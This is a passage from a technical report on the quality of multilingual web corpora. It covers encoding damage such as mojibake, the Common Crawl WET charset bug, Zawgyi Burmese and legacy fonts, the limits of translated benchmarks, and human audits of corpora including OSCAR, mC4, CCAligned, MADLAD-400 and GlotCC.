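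This test can't show whether the classifier recognises good writing that doesn't resemble an encyclopedia. For languages outside the largest 100, the classifier's scores mostly agreed with ratings from three large language models, but those models may also be unreliable in these languages.

### What translated benchmarks can show

Filtering raises average benchmark scores in most of these experiments. But seven of the eight tests that Penedo and colleagues used for French are translations from English. MMLU, for example, includes questions on American history and law. A filter that favours text resembling English educational pages could raise scores on such tests while removing local knowledge that the tests don't cover. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't measure bias or diversity, and that translated tests have problems with "cultural alignment".

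Their detailed results allow a rough check of this concern. The table shows the change in scores, in percentage points, after they added FineWeb2's rule-based filters. The local exams consist of questions from the countries where people speak the language.

| Language | Translated HellaSwag | Translated MMLU | Local exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +1.9 | not used | +0.1 |
| Chinese | +2.8 | not used | +0.5 to +1.5 |
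| French | +4.5 | +0.6 | not used |
| Russian | +2.2 | +0.7 | not used |
| Thai | +2.8 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Turkish | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The largest gains are on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test. Gains on exams are small, whether the questions are translated or local, and many of the changes could be noise. The filters seem to help with fluent, sensible text much more than with facts. The results show no clear sign that the filters damage local knowledge, but the HellaSwag gains aren't evidence that they preserve it.

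Trained classifiers have produced better results. In Turki and colleagues' experiments, filtering raised accuracy on CMMLU, a Chinese-language test, from 32.1% to 36.1%. In French, INCLUDE scores rose from 38.7% without the classifier to 42.2% when it kept the top 10% of text and 47.3% when it kept the top 15%, so the stricter setting had discarded useful text.

The INCLUDE result is partly circular, because this classifier's training examples of good text included questions from INCLUDE and translated MMLU. The classifier may score pages higher because they look like exams, and Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether it learned to detect quality or shared formatting. This objection doesn't apply to the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained on ratings of web pages and still raised INCLUDE scores slightly.

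Translated tests could mislead if traces of English wording in the questions help models guess the answers. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, estimated this effect by translating Chinese versions of English questions back into English. Three OpenAI models scored 2.2 points higher on the original questions than on the back-translations. Without one model that often gave answers in the wrong format, the gap was 1.5 points and could have been chance. Leftover English wording therefore seems to be a minor problem.

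The choice of questions may matter more. GPT-4o beat Alibaba's Qwen-Max on Chinese MMLU, 78.4% to 72.7%, but Qwen-Max led on the Chinese part of INCLUDE, 85.1% to 78.2%. The two tests differ in subject and difficulty, so translation may not explain the reversal. Still, a developer could choose a different model, or a different filter, depending on the test. Lin and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that translated benchmarks correlate less with local people's judgments (0.47) than locally written ones do (0.68).

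*Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the English bias of benchmarks. Developers can mark which translated questions are culturally neutral or write new questions from local sources. Only the new questions would show whether a filter had removed local knowledge. Such tests are scarce for small languages, and Penedo and colleagues could evaluate their pipeline in only 14 of the more than 1,000 languages it covers.

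## Text lost or garbled by encoding failures

When software turns a page's bytes into the wrong characters, language identifiers and filters treat well-written text as gibberish. The cause can be the wrong encoding, a special font, several code points for the same letter, or a PDF with no usable text inside it.

### Reading bytes with the wrong encoding

UTF-8 stores the Hindi letter न (*na*) as three bytes, E0 A4 A8. In Windows-1252, an older Western European encoding, those bytes stand for the characters à, ¤ and ¨. A program that reads a UTF-8 Hindi page as Windows-1252 therefore turns न into "à¤¨". Every letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, starts with E0 followed by A4 or A5, so the whole page becomes a string of "à¤" and "à¥" with another symbol after each. The language identifier then receives Latin letters and symbols instead of Hindi.

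This kind of mojibake is usually repairable. Encoding "à¤¨" as Windows-1252 restores the bytes E0 A4 A8, which decode as UTF-8 to न.

Decoding Windows-1252 text as UTF-8 can destroy letters. Windows-1252 stores the Swedish letter å as the single byte E5. In UTF-8, E5 is the first byte of a three-byte character, and the next two bytes must fall within a particular range. In *år* ("year"), the next byte is an ordinary r, which is outside that range, so the decoder replaces E5 with a replacement character, which most fonts draw as a question mark in a black diamond. The word *är* ("is") begins with E4, which fails in the same way. Both words come out as a replacement character followed by r, and the original byte is lost.

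A Swedish page damaged like this is still mostly legible, but a Russian one isn't. Windows-1251, an older encoding for Cyrillic, stores the six letters of Привет ("hello") as six bytes that are all invalid when read as UTF-8, so the output is six replacement characters.

### The Common Crawl bug

The destructive mistake affected years of Common Crawl's ready-made text files, called WET files. In November 2016, a user reported that a Japanese page from that September's crawl had turned into junk. The page was in Shift_JIS, an older Japanese encoding, and most of its text had become replacement characters. Sebastian Nagel (2016), who works on the crawl, found in the code that the text extractor neither detected a page's encoding nor used the one given in the page or its headers.

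Common Crawl's *Charset Detection Bug in WET Records* confirms that charset detection for pages not in UTF-8 didn't work before November 2016, and says that later crawls should have significantly fewer errors. The bug didn't affect the raw pages, so anyone can still recover the text by repeating the extraction.

The only figures on the damage come from a user of Common Crawl. *Character encoding errors in old dumps* (de la Rosa, 2021) describes how the National Library of Norway processed Common Crawl's snapshot 2013-20 to train models for the Nordic languages. The team removed near-duplicates, then compared the amount of text in each language before and after dropping every document with encoding errors. The last column is calculated from the published sizes.

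| Language | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 365 MB | 264 MB | 28% |
| Norwegian | 3.6 GB | 2.9 GB | 19% |
| Danish | 3.8 GB | 3.1 GB | 18% |
| Swedish | 9.3 GB | 8.0 GB | 14% |

These percentages measure how much text is in documents with errors, not how much text is garbled. A long article with one damaged word counts in full. A page so badly damaged that it never got a Nordic label isn't in the table at all. Some of the errors may have been on the websites before Common Crawl extracted the text. So the figures are best read as the share of text removed by cleaning one old snapshot, which was about a fifth for Norwegian.

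The losses for Russian or Japanese could be much larger, because a page in an older encoding would lose nearly all its letters. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for these languages, or for the other snapshots made before the repair.

The RedPajama-V2 corpus certainly contains affected files, because it was made from the WET files of all 84 monthly snapshots between 2014 and April 2023 (*RedPajama*, 2024). It covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. English has few characters that the bug could damage, but the other four languages use accented letters all the time. Damaged pages probably stayed in, because the corpus keeps high-perplexity text so that users can do their own filtering.

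The bug's effect on other corpora depends on whether their builders started from the WET files or the raw pages. mC4 drew on all 71 snapshots available at the time, according to *mT5* (2020), and *CulturaX* (2023) combined mC4 with OSCAR. *MADLAD-400* (2023) used every snapshot up to August 2022. All three cover the affected years. CC-100 avoided the bug because it came from 2018 snapshots (*Multilingual Large Language Models*, 2024), and FineWeb avoided it because its builders worked from the raw pages.

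### Burmese in two encodings

Choosing the right encoding doesn't help if the author's font uses the code points for different characters. The best-documented case is Zawgyi, for years the usual font for writing Burmese online. It uses the same code points as Unicode's main Myanmar block, U+1000 to U+109F, but assigns many of them to different signs.

*Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018), a conference talk about Google's work on the problem, explains where the extra signs come from. Unicode uses 80 of the block's 160 code points for Burmese and the rest for other languages of Myanmar, while Zawgyi uses all 160 for Burmese. For example, the sign for *r* wraps around its consonant and needs different shapes for wide and narrow letters. Unicode has one code point for this sign and lets the font choose the shape, while Zawgyi has up to eight.

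The two systems also put signs in a different order. Here is how they store မြန်မာ ("Myanmar"):

| Position | Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+1019, the letter *m* | U+103B, the sign for *r* |
| 2 | U+103C, the sign for *r* | U+1019, the letter *m* |
| 3 | U+1014, the letter *n* | U+1014, the letter *n* |
| 4 | U+103A, a mark that silences the vowel | U+1039, the same mark |
| 5 | U+1019, the letter *m* | U+1019, the letter *m* |
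| 6 | U+102C, the vowel *a* | U+102C, the vowel *a* |

Both versions look the same on screen with the right font. But when the Zawgyi version is read as Unicode, it starts with a sign for *y* that has no consonant to attach to, because U+103B stands for *y* in Unicode.

Burmese text is valid UTF-8 whether it is written in Zawgyi or standard Unicode, so a page's declared encoding doesn't show which one it uses. Nearly all websites now use UTF-8, but their Burmese text may still be in Zawgyi.

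The only way to tell the two apart is to look at which code points tend to follow which. Google's detector, in an open-source library called Myanmar Tools, uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each code point depends on the one before it. The detector has one set of probabilities for Unicode text, $P_U$, and another for Zawgyi, $P_Z$. For a text with code points $c_1, c_2, \dots$ it calculates

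$$S = \sum_i \ln \frac{P_U(c_{i+1} \mid c_i)}{P_Z(c_{i+1} \mid c_i)}, \qquad P(\text{Zawgyi}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{S}}$$

A positive score means the text is probably Unicode, and a negative score means it's probably Zawgyi. A word that starts with U+103B lowers the score sharply, because that sign has to follow a consonant in Unicode. In Carr and colleagues' two examples, a score of −24.0 gives a Zawgyi probability of 1.0000 and a score of +10.7 gives 0.0000.

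Short texts have few pairs of code points to score, so their totals can stay near zero. Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar* also notes that some strings are valid in both Zawgyi and Unicode, so no detector can be perfect. When Google ran its detector on search queries from mid-2017, 78.7% were clearly Zawgyi, 0.9% were clearly Unicode and 20.5% were uncertain. The converter left most of the uncertain queries unchanged, so it didn't matter which encoding they used. For the remaining 3% of queries, Google could search for both versions.

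Facebook built its detector on the same method. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* explains that the company trained its model on public posts whose encoding it already knew, because posts are shorter than web pages and have more slang and typos. Accuracy was still lower on short comments and messages. Publishers in Myanmar also often put both Zawgyi and Unicode versions in the same post. A detector that assigns one encoding to the whole text will mislabel half of such a post.

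A crude Zawgyi detector can do more harm than no detector. Google used to identify Zawgyi with handwritten rules that treated code points outside the Burmese part of the Unicode block as a sign of it. Mon and Shan, two other languages of Myanmar, use those code points for their own letters, so Google's search index "converted" correct Mon and Shan pages into nonsense. Corpus builders who clean Burmese text with similar old rules could be ruining their Mon and Shan text.

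Researchers who collect Burmese text from the web keep finding Zawgyi. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) describes about 28 million unique lines from Common Crawl and an older collection. The Common Crawl text mixed Zawgyi and Unicode. Kudugunta and colleagues say that a "large fraction" of web text in Myanmar script is Zawgyi, and they converted every document the detector scored above 50%. Facebook has since pushed users towards Unicode, but *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) warns that raw web datasets may still contain the older encoding.

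The published evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "a large fraction". The 78.7% figure comes from search queries, which depend on people's phones, and is weak evidence about web pages. It's also unclear how much Zawgyi text is discarded by language identifiers before anyone can convert it.

### Fonts that redraw Latin letters

Many older fonts work more simply than Zawgyi. The writer types ordinary letters and digits, and the font draws other characters in their place. In *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022) describe Google's attempt to extend machine translation to more than a thousand languages. They found non-Unicode fonts for Ewe, Kashmiri, Meiteilon, Mooré, Navajo and Tamazight, usually in work delivered by professional translators, which suggests that the practice did not end with the 1990s.

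The researchers decoded three of the fonts by copying text from a PDF into an editor that didn't have the font, then matching the two by eye. In the font for Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, the digit 3 appears as ʋ and the digit 4 as ɔ, so the language's own name, *Eʋegbe*, would be stored as "E3egbe".

A language identifier trained on normal Ewe may not recognise text like this. If it does, a filter for technical junk may still remove the text because its many digits make it look like code. Kudugunta and colleagues marked a sentence as questionable if over 20% of its characters were digits or certain symbols, and the GlotCC corpus has a similar rule.

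Bapna and colleagues found plenty of Bengali-script text in Meiteilon, the main language of the Indian state of Manipur, but almost none in Meetei Mayek, the language's own script. They assumed that Meetei Mayek was archaic or rare until speakers told them that it was becoming the state's main script. The researchers think Meetei Mayek text was probably online, but in fonts that their identifier couldn't read. They eventually used a program to convert their Bengali-script corpus to Meetei Mayek.

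That explanation is plausible, but they didn't count the hidden pages. They also say that literacy in Meetei Mayek is still quite low and that most Meiteilon online is in Bengali script, so some of the shortage is probably real. Their wider claim, that some languages have a "large, hidden portion" of text in such fonts, is also an informed guess.

Once someone has identified a font, converting text from it is routine. *ChakmaNMT* (2024) describes a collection of poems, stories and textbooks in Chakma, a language of Bangladesh and India. The documents used several fonts, each with its own arrangement of letters. The researchers wrote a converter for seven of them and ended up with 42,783 text samples.

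Conversion can also introduce errors. *Linguistic Resources for Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili* (2020) reports that converting text from an older encoding left extra punctuation, invalid characters and misspelled words in a corpus of three Indian languages. A strict quality filter might then remove the converted text as badly written.

### One letter, several code points

Even in Unicode text with a normal font, writers sometimes use different characters for the same letter. Chechen and several other languages of the Caucasus have a letter called palochka, which looks like a capital I and is missing from many keyboards. People write the Chechen word for "thing" with a palochka (хӀума), the digit 1 (х1ума) or a Latin I (хIума). Readers barely notice the difference, but a program treats the three spellings as different words.

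Bapna and colleagues measured how common each version was in the Chechen text they had crawled.

| Character | Share of data (%) |
|---|---|
| Latin capital I | 33.6 |
| Digit 1 | 30.4 |
| Ukrainian capital І | 4.2 |
| Palochka, the correct letter | 3.8 |
| Latin small l | 2.8 |
| Greek capital iota | 0.4 |

The percentages are probably shares of sentences that contain each character, because the matching figures for Chuvash, a language of Russia, add up to well over 100. Some of the 1s may be ordinary numbers and some of the Is may be Roman numerals, but the correct letter is still clearly the exception.

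Caswell and colleagues warn that their language identifier might not handle properly typed Chechen well, because their Chechen samples used the digit 1 in place of the correct letter. A wordlist filter that includes only one of the spellings would miss text that uses the others.

Bapna and colleagues tested whether the choice of character affects translation by replacing every instance of the letter in their test sentences and translating each version into English. They scored the results with chrF, which gives higher scores to translations that share more short character sequences with a human translation.

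| Source languages | Correct letters | Substitute | Score, correct | Score, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adyghe, Avar, Chechen | Palochka | Digit 1 | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| Chuvash | Cyrillic ӑ, ӗ, ҫ | Latin ă, ĕ, ç | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Akan, Bambara, Dyula, Ewe | ɛ, ɔ | Greek ε, small capital ᴐ | 33.6 | 25.8 |
| Akan, Bambara, Dyula, Ewe | ɛ, ɔ | 3 and ) | 33.6 | 25.3 |

Substituting letters made almost no difference for the languages of the Caucasus. Chuvash scored slightly better with the wrong letters. These were far more common than the correct ones in the crawled text, so they were probably more common in the model's training data too. Scores for the four West African languages fell by about a quarter. The substitutes there, such as 3 for ɛ and ) for ɔ, are what people type in casual messages, as in "aho)f3" for the Akan word *ahoɔfɛ*, so a model that handles only the official letters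 will do worst on everyday writing.

The test used a single translation model from 2022, and newer ones may do better. It also used sentences whose language was already known, so the translation scores don't measure how often a language identifier discards a page because of its variant letters.

The same problem affects languages written in versions of the Arabic script. For example, Persian and Arabic keyboards produce different code points for the letter *ye*, though the two can look identical in the middle of a word. *PALI* (2023), a language identification test for these scripts, attributes such inconsistencies largely to keyboards and unifies the characters before using the text.

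In South and Southeast Asian scripts, a stray space can have a similar effect. Many of these scripts have a sign called a virama, which removes a consonant's built-in vowel and often joins that consonant to the next. Kudugunta and colleagues found text in which a space separated the virama from its letter, splitting words in two. Of the 498 languages they reviewed, eight had a significant amount of this damage. They deleted the extra spaces in 40 languages, which repaired the text without discarding any.

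### PDFs without readable text

A PDF can display correctly and still contain no usable text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) explains that drawing a page and extracting its text are separate processes. A program draws the page by looking up each character code in the font and painting the shape it finds. Extracting the text requires a table that maps each code to a Unicode character. If the PDF has no such table, the extractor tries to work out the characters from the font's internal names for its shapes. If those names are missing too, it treats the raw codes as Unicode.

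With an old font, this last resort produces nonsense. In Baamini, a popular Tamil font, the word தமிழ் ("Tamil") has the same character codes as "jkpo;". The word prints correctly, but the extractor outputs "jkpo;".

Such text is common in South Asian government documents. In *Samanantar*, Ramesh, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2021) collected public documents as training data for translation between English and Indian languages. These were papers from the Tamil Nadu government and speeches from the parliament of Bangladesh and three Indian state assemblies. Most were scans or used proprietary encodings, so standard PDF software couldn't extract the text. The researchers instead used optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the letters from an image of the page.

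Sri Lanka has the same problem in both Tamil and Sinhala. *Adapting the Tesseract Open-Source OCR Engine for Tamil and Sinhala Legacy Fonts* (Vasantharajan, Tharmalingam and Thayasiyam, 2021) reports more than 20 legacy fonts in the government's 2017 gazette alone. The PDFs generally don't include the fonts, so anyone decoding the text has to find them first, and some are no longer maintained.

OCR removes the need to search for fonts but introduces its own errors. Vasantharajan and colleagues trained Tesseract, a free OCR program, on ten Tamil and ten Sinhala fonts. The table shows the average share of characters and words it misread.

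| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil characters | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Tamil words | 39.7% | 20.6% |
| Sinhala characters | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| Sinhala words | 35.0% | 26.6% |

Even after training, one Tamil word in five and one Sinhala word in four had a mistake. Error rates by font ranged from under 3% of words in the easiest Tamil fonts to 68% in the hardest. These averages are rough because the test used only about 77 words per font. The team still extracted about 2.1 million words of Tamil and 2.2 million of Sinhala, which shows how much text can be in documents that a normal pipeline can't use.

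Tamil and Sinhala at least have OCR programs that can be improved. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) found that OCR models still perform poorly on all but a handful of scripts, so OCR may not recover text in a language like Meiteilon.

Languages written in the Latin alphabet have milder versions of the problem. *Sunflower* (2025), a project on Ugandan languages, found that PDFs from varied sources tended to yield wrong characters. *Climbing the Ladder* (2026) describes the archive of *Arba Sicula*, a journal in Sicilian and English. Most issues before 1998 are scans, and their embedded OCR text has no accents on the vowels. The researchers excluded the scans and trained their model only on the later issues, partly because of the missing accents and partly because they think the journal's Sicilian improved at about that time. Old documents are the most likely to have this sort of embedded text, so excluding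 bad OCR in practice also removes old writing.

How many of the PDFs in Common Crawl have a missing or useless text layer, and in which languages, appears to be unknown.

### Labels for garbled text

Garbled text that isn't discarded can end up in a small language's corpus, like the garbled PDFs that Caswell and colleagues found under the Varhadi label. To prevent this, Kargaran and colleagues taught their identifier, GlotLID, to recognise six kinds of noise before they used it to build GlotCC.

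| Kind of noise | How they got examples | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic PDFs misread as Latin letters | Web searches for runs of i, j and l | Latin-script noise |
| Letters separated by spaces | Made from ordinary text | Latin-script noise |
| Binary files, such as images | Opened the files as text | Latin-script noise |
| Mojibake in Latin letters | Web searches for strings like "áàãà" | Latin-script noise |
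| Mojibake in Arabic letters | Web searches for typical symbols and letters | Arabic-script noise |
| Replacement characters | Inserted at random into text | Unknown-script noise |

The searches work because mojibake is regular. In UTF-8, most Arabic letters start with the byte D8 or D9. Windows-1256, an older Arabic encoding, uses those two bytes for the letters ط and ظ. UTF-8 Arabic text decoded as Windows-1256 therefore has a ط or a ظ in front of nearly every character. Kargaran and colleagues list these two letters as a clue.

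These labels should make a small language's corpus cleaner, but they don't recover any writing. Kargaran and colleagues' example of Arabic mojibake is a page from August 2010 on the website of *Al-Jazirah*, a Saudi newspaper. A person wrote that text in good Arabic. If the damage is reversible, a program could restore it, but the noise label removes it along with misread image files. Nobody seems to have counted how many pages these labels remove, or what share of them could be repaired.

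An identifier can also treat each combination of language and encoding as a separate category. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) traces this approach back to 1999. With a label for "Burmese in Zawgyi", a corpus builder would know which converter to run. Most research on language identification has assumed that all documents use the same encoding. Adding such labels would require sample text in each old font, and for languages like Ewe and Mooré, the samples would probably have to come from people who still type in those fonts.

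## What audits of large multilingual corpora found

For years, few developers read samples of the multilingual corpora they used. They mostly judged a corpus by training models on its text in a handful of large languages. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) checked about 21,000 sentences from 205 language-specific corpora in five widely used collections. In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half of the sampled sentences were usable.

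### A hundred lines per language

Two of the collections, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary text. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, are parallel corpora, in which each sentence comes with a supposed translation, usually to or from English. Developers use them to train translation systems.

The researchers recruited 51 volunteers from the language-technology community, who between them knew about 70 languages well. For each language they drew 100 random lines, or took every line if there were fewer. They chose the smallest languages in each collection, plus others for which they had a speaker, so the results represent small languages better than the collections as a whole. One person labelled each line. The researchers asked labellers to be lenient about clumsy translations and stray foreign words, because the aim was to find an upper limit on quality.

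| Label | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Correct, natural sentence | A line about South Africa's constitution in English and Northern Sotho |
| Correct but short | "movies, dad" with the Italian "cinema, papà" |
| Correct but boilerplate | "Reference number: 13634" in English and Lingala |
| Wrong translation | "24 March 2018" with "14 Novembro 2018" |
| Wrong language | An Irish sentence labelled as Zaza, a language of Turkey |
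| Not language | The product code "TSA PM704 _" labelled as Tswana |

In the next table, the top three labels count as correct. The first average gives every language equal weight, and the second weights each language by its number of sentences.

| Collection | Languages audited | Correct, equal weights (%) | Correct, weighted by size (%) | Languages under 50% correct | Languages with nothing correct |
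|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 51 | 87 | 99 | 11 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76 | 83 | 4 | 0 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72 | 93 | 9 | 0 |
| CCAligned | 65 | 29 | 54 | 44 | 7 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24 | 51 | 19 | 1 |

The gap between the two averages helps explain why these problems went unreported. A random sentence from mC4 has a 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, where the text is nearly all good. Someone who skims the whole collection will therefore think it is fine.

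WikiMatrix did worst mainly because of bad translations. Its builders matched sentences from different Wikipedias, and many pairs had the same form but different facts. One pair matches an English sentence about Sarasota's local time with a Norwegian one about Miami's. A translation model trained on such pairs may learn to change facts.

Larger corpora tended to be cleaner in all five collections, but some large ones were still mostly incorrect. mC4 has 7.8 million sentences labelled Marathi, a major language of western India, but only 40% of those sampled were correct. CCAligned has 6.6 million sentence pairs for Tagalog, but only 13% of those sampled were correct.

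### Fifteen corpora with nothing correct

Seven of the 15 corpora without a single correct line in the sample are from OSCAR. These seven contain only 207 sentences in total, and two of them have one sentence each. Nobody could have trained a useful model on them even if every sentence had been correct, so their main effect was to add seven languages to OSCAR's list.

Many people write Arabic, Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters online, but the corpora labelled as containing this kind of text were among the worst in the audit. CCAligned's corpus of Arabic in Latin letters has 5.6 million sentence pairs, and 96% of the sample wasn't language at all. mC4's corpus of Japanese in Latin letters contained Spanish, French, English and Portuguese.

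For the larger corpora, a sample of 100 can't prove that there is no usable text. If 3% of the Arabic pairs were good, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing only bad ones, and 3% of that corpus is 168,000 pairs. The volunteers read every line of the nine smallest of the 15 corpora, so the result for those nine is certain.

### Wrong languages and wrong codes

Much of the text in mC4 labeled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, a related language spoken in Rwanda. mC4's language identifier had no label for Kinyarwanda. It also had no label for Twi, a language of Ghana, and classified much of the Twi text as Hawaiian, although the two languages are unrelated. Reviewers marked 58% of the Shona sample and 34% of the Hawaiian sample as the wrong language.

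Other errors were in the codes that identify languages. For this check, Kreutzer and colleagues added JW300, a parallel corpus made from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. They found 83 nonstandard or wrong codes across the collections, 70 of them in JW300. Of these, 48 were sign-language codes attached to text in a spoken language, usually English or Spanish. The corpus for Zambian Sign Language paired English sentences with copies of themselves. The text was probably mislabeled because the web pages had videos with sign-language interpretation.

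CCAligned limited language codes to two letters, so its builders shortened some codes and invented others. Shan, a language of Myanmar, was labeled "qa". OSCAR used *als*, the standard code for Tosk Albanian, for Swiss German and related dialects, the mix-up Caswell and colleagues had warned about.

A valid code can also be ambiguous. WikiMatrix has separate corpora for Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, and a fourth for Serbo-Croatian, a term that covers all three. A user can't tell from the labels which language the fourth corpus contains. The researchers counted 59 codes with this kind of overlap, in addition to the 83.

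### How well non-speakers can judge

Speakers of small languages are hard to recruit, so the researchers tested whether non-speakers could label the text. A non-speaker used dictionaries, web searches and clues such as mismatched numbers to label lines that a speaker had already labelled. The two agreed on whether a line was correct for 79% of lines from CCAligned and 98% of lines from OSCAR. When all six labels were compared separately, agreement on CCAligned ranged from 41% for Yoruba to 73% for Bambara.

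Kreutzer and colleagues call this strong evidence that annotators don't need to be proficient in a language to label it well. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because in many samples nearly every line had the same correct label.

| CCAligned sample | Correct lines (%) | Agreement from rejecting every line unread (%) | Non-speaker's agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bambara | 6 | 94 | 96 |
| Javanese | 5 | 95 | 92 |
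| Italian | 36 | 64 | 69 |
| Turkish | 45 | 55 | 64 |

People who don't speak a language can usually tell when a corpus in that language is rubbish, and this is enough to stop a bad release. When about half of the corpus is good, they are much less reliable at picking out the good half.

### "Representation washing"

When a corpus lists 150 languages, language technology appears to be catching up for all of them. Kreutzer and colleagues worry that researchers will then turn to other problems even though the data for some of those languages is worthless, which they call "representation washing". If a model trained on a bad Wolof corpus does badly on Wolof, people may also conclude that the language is unusually hard for models.

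The auditors recommend that anyone who publishes or uses a corpus read 100 sentences per language and write down the known faults. They also advise against releasing a corpus with almost no text in its stated language. But they don't want builders to discard every noisy corpus, because one with some real text still has value.

Cleaning such a corpus afterwards is difficult. The researchers ran a transformer language identifier over the CCAligned corpora that were less than half correct. Median precision rose from 14% to 44%, but recall fell by 77.5%. The Lingala corpus shrank from about 22,000 pairs to 3,000.

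### The MADLAD-400 audit

Google's MADLAD-400, released in 2023, put much of this advice into practice. Sneha Kudugunta and Isaac Caswell, who had both worked on the earlier audit, looked at 20 documents from each of the 498 languages in a preliminary version. They divided the languages partly by which scripts they could read. Because they couldn't speak most of them, they searched the web for sentences from the documents and looked for clues on the pages they found.

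| Problem noted | Languages (of 498) |
|---|---|
| Large amounts of Bible text | 141 |
| Many short documents | 42 |
| Large amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text | 37 |
| Noise | 28 |
| Boilerplate | 15 |
| Pornography | 10 |
| Marked for removal | 77 |

Kudugunta and colleagues renamed or merged five corpora that were in the wrong language and asked speakers of the same or related languages about six that looked suspicious. They also added a filter for pornographic terms, which removed 17% of the Chinese documents and 56% of the Chinese text by file size.

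They dropped 79 languages and released 419. They excluded a language if most of its text was noise or if it had 20 documents or fewer, citing the earlier warning about representation washing. The dropped corpora include Chittagonian from Bangladesh, Soga and Nyoro from Uganda, and Hindi and Telugu in Latin letters.

Dropping a language also removes its genuine text. If a corpus has 10,000 documents, 4,000 of them real, and nobody can find a way to filter out the noise, the rule discards all 10,000. Yet the cleaned release includes Banggai, a language of Indonesia, with seven documents. Leaving out a mostly wrong corpus is safer for users who can't read the language, but a speaker willing to sort through it would rather have the 10,000 documents. MADLAD-400 has a noisy version and a clean one, but the dropped languages are missing from both.

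The method can miss bad text. If a tenth of a language's documents are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them. The researchers also say that non-speakers couldn't detect clumsy or machine-generated writing, which may teach a model bad grammar even if it is in the right language.

### Inspections of later corpora

Kreutzer and colleagues noted that their labels had no category for text that is in the right language but reads unnaturally. The second release of the HPLT corpora added one. According to *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), native or fluent speakers recorded whether each document was mostly in the right language, whether it looked unnatural, such as a list of search terms, and whether it was pornographic.

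The reviewers read 200 documents per language, 50 from each of four groups of crawls, without knowing which group a document came from. This makes the comparison between old and new crawls fair, but the samples are small. If five of 50 documents are in the wrong language, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%.

*HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes assessing trillions of tokens in hundreds of languages as "an impossible proposition". Its builders combine human inspection with automatic statistics and test models, and they publish a report and samples for each language so that users can examine the data themselves.

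GlotCC has the best published scores of the broad corpora. Kargaran and colleagues picked 653 of its languages at random and checked up to 20 pages from each. On average, 93% of a language's pages were in the right language, and the median was 100%. The true average may be a little lower, because they left out any language they couldn't identify. The figure also can't be compared directly with mC4's 72%, which is based on single sentences, judged for many languages by readers who knew the language.

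Many languages in GlotCC have very little text. Of its 1,275 labels, 566 have fewer than ten documents, with a median of two, and another 360 have between 10 and 99. A corpus of two correctly labelled pages passes the audit but barely covers a language. More than 40% of the documents in these two groups come from well-known religious websites, so GlotCC still has the bias towards scripture that the MADLAD-400 audit found.

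Some of the older faults are now less common. GlotCC's labels combine a three-letter language code with a script, as in "rus-Cyrl" for Russian in Cyrillic. Its language identifier uses merged codes and has labels for noise, which should also prevent some of these faults.

Identifiers still mislabel text in languages they don't know. GlotCC's identifier has more than 2,000 labels, but an audit of the corpus found ten languages it didn't cover, including Gunwinggu, from northern Australia, and Mara Chin, a Sino-Tibetan language. Identifiers also still have trouble with dialects and with languages that have larger relatives. HPLT's "Bosnian" corpus contains Serbian, and most of the text labelled Moroccan Arabic in FineWeb2 is mislabelled.

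Lombard, a regional language of northern Italy, has been audited this way twice. A 2021 audit found that 13% of the sampled English–Lombard pairs from WikiMatrix were correct. For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), a native speaker of the Brescian variety applied the same labels to Lombard corpora. One supposedly Lombard sentence is Chinese written in Latin letters. Another is the string "Ïå÷ü 50õ50 ñì, èç 10 - ìì ëèñòà", with "Tues, 1/10 - This Is Us" as its English translation.

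This string, which the study uses as its example of text that isn't language, is repairable mojibake. Encoding it as Windows-1252 and decoding the result as Windows-1251 produces Russian for a stove of 50 by 50 centimetres made from 10-millimetre sheet. An encoding error had turned a Russian product description into accented Latin letters, which a program then labelled as Lombard.

AI agents may make audits cheaper. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an agent-run audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2.

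### Text that was removed before the audit

All of these audits measure precision. They don't measure recall, because the genuine text that a pipeline lost isn't in the corpus. Suppose the web has 10,000 pages in some language. One builder publishes 10,000 pages, of which 9,500 are genuine, and another publishes 1,000, of which 950 are genuine. Both corpora have 95% precision, but the second builder lost more than nine tenths of the pages in that language.

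The percentage alone can be misleading, as the published results for Javanese show. The last column gives each corpus's size multiplied by its audit score.

| Collection | Javanese sentences or pairs | Correct in sample (%) | Estimated number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 2,350 | 97 | 2,300 |
| mC4 | 581,528 | 53 | 307,000 |
| CCAligned | 1,513,974 | 5 | 76,000 |

mC4 looks much worse than OSCAR but has over a hundred times as many correct sentences. Most of that difference could be due to the crawls, since mC4 used 71 snapshots and OSCAR one, so the table doesn't show which pipeline lost more Javanese. But quantity matters to a model. Across 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the scores of a translation model trained partly on CCAligned and WikiMatrix. The share of correct sentences had a correlation of 0.44 with translation quality, the size of the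 corpus 0.66, and the estimated number of correct sentences 0.73.

MADLAD-400's two versions give an idea of how much text the final filters remove.

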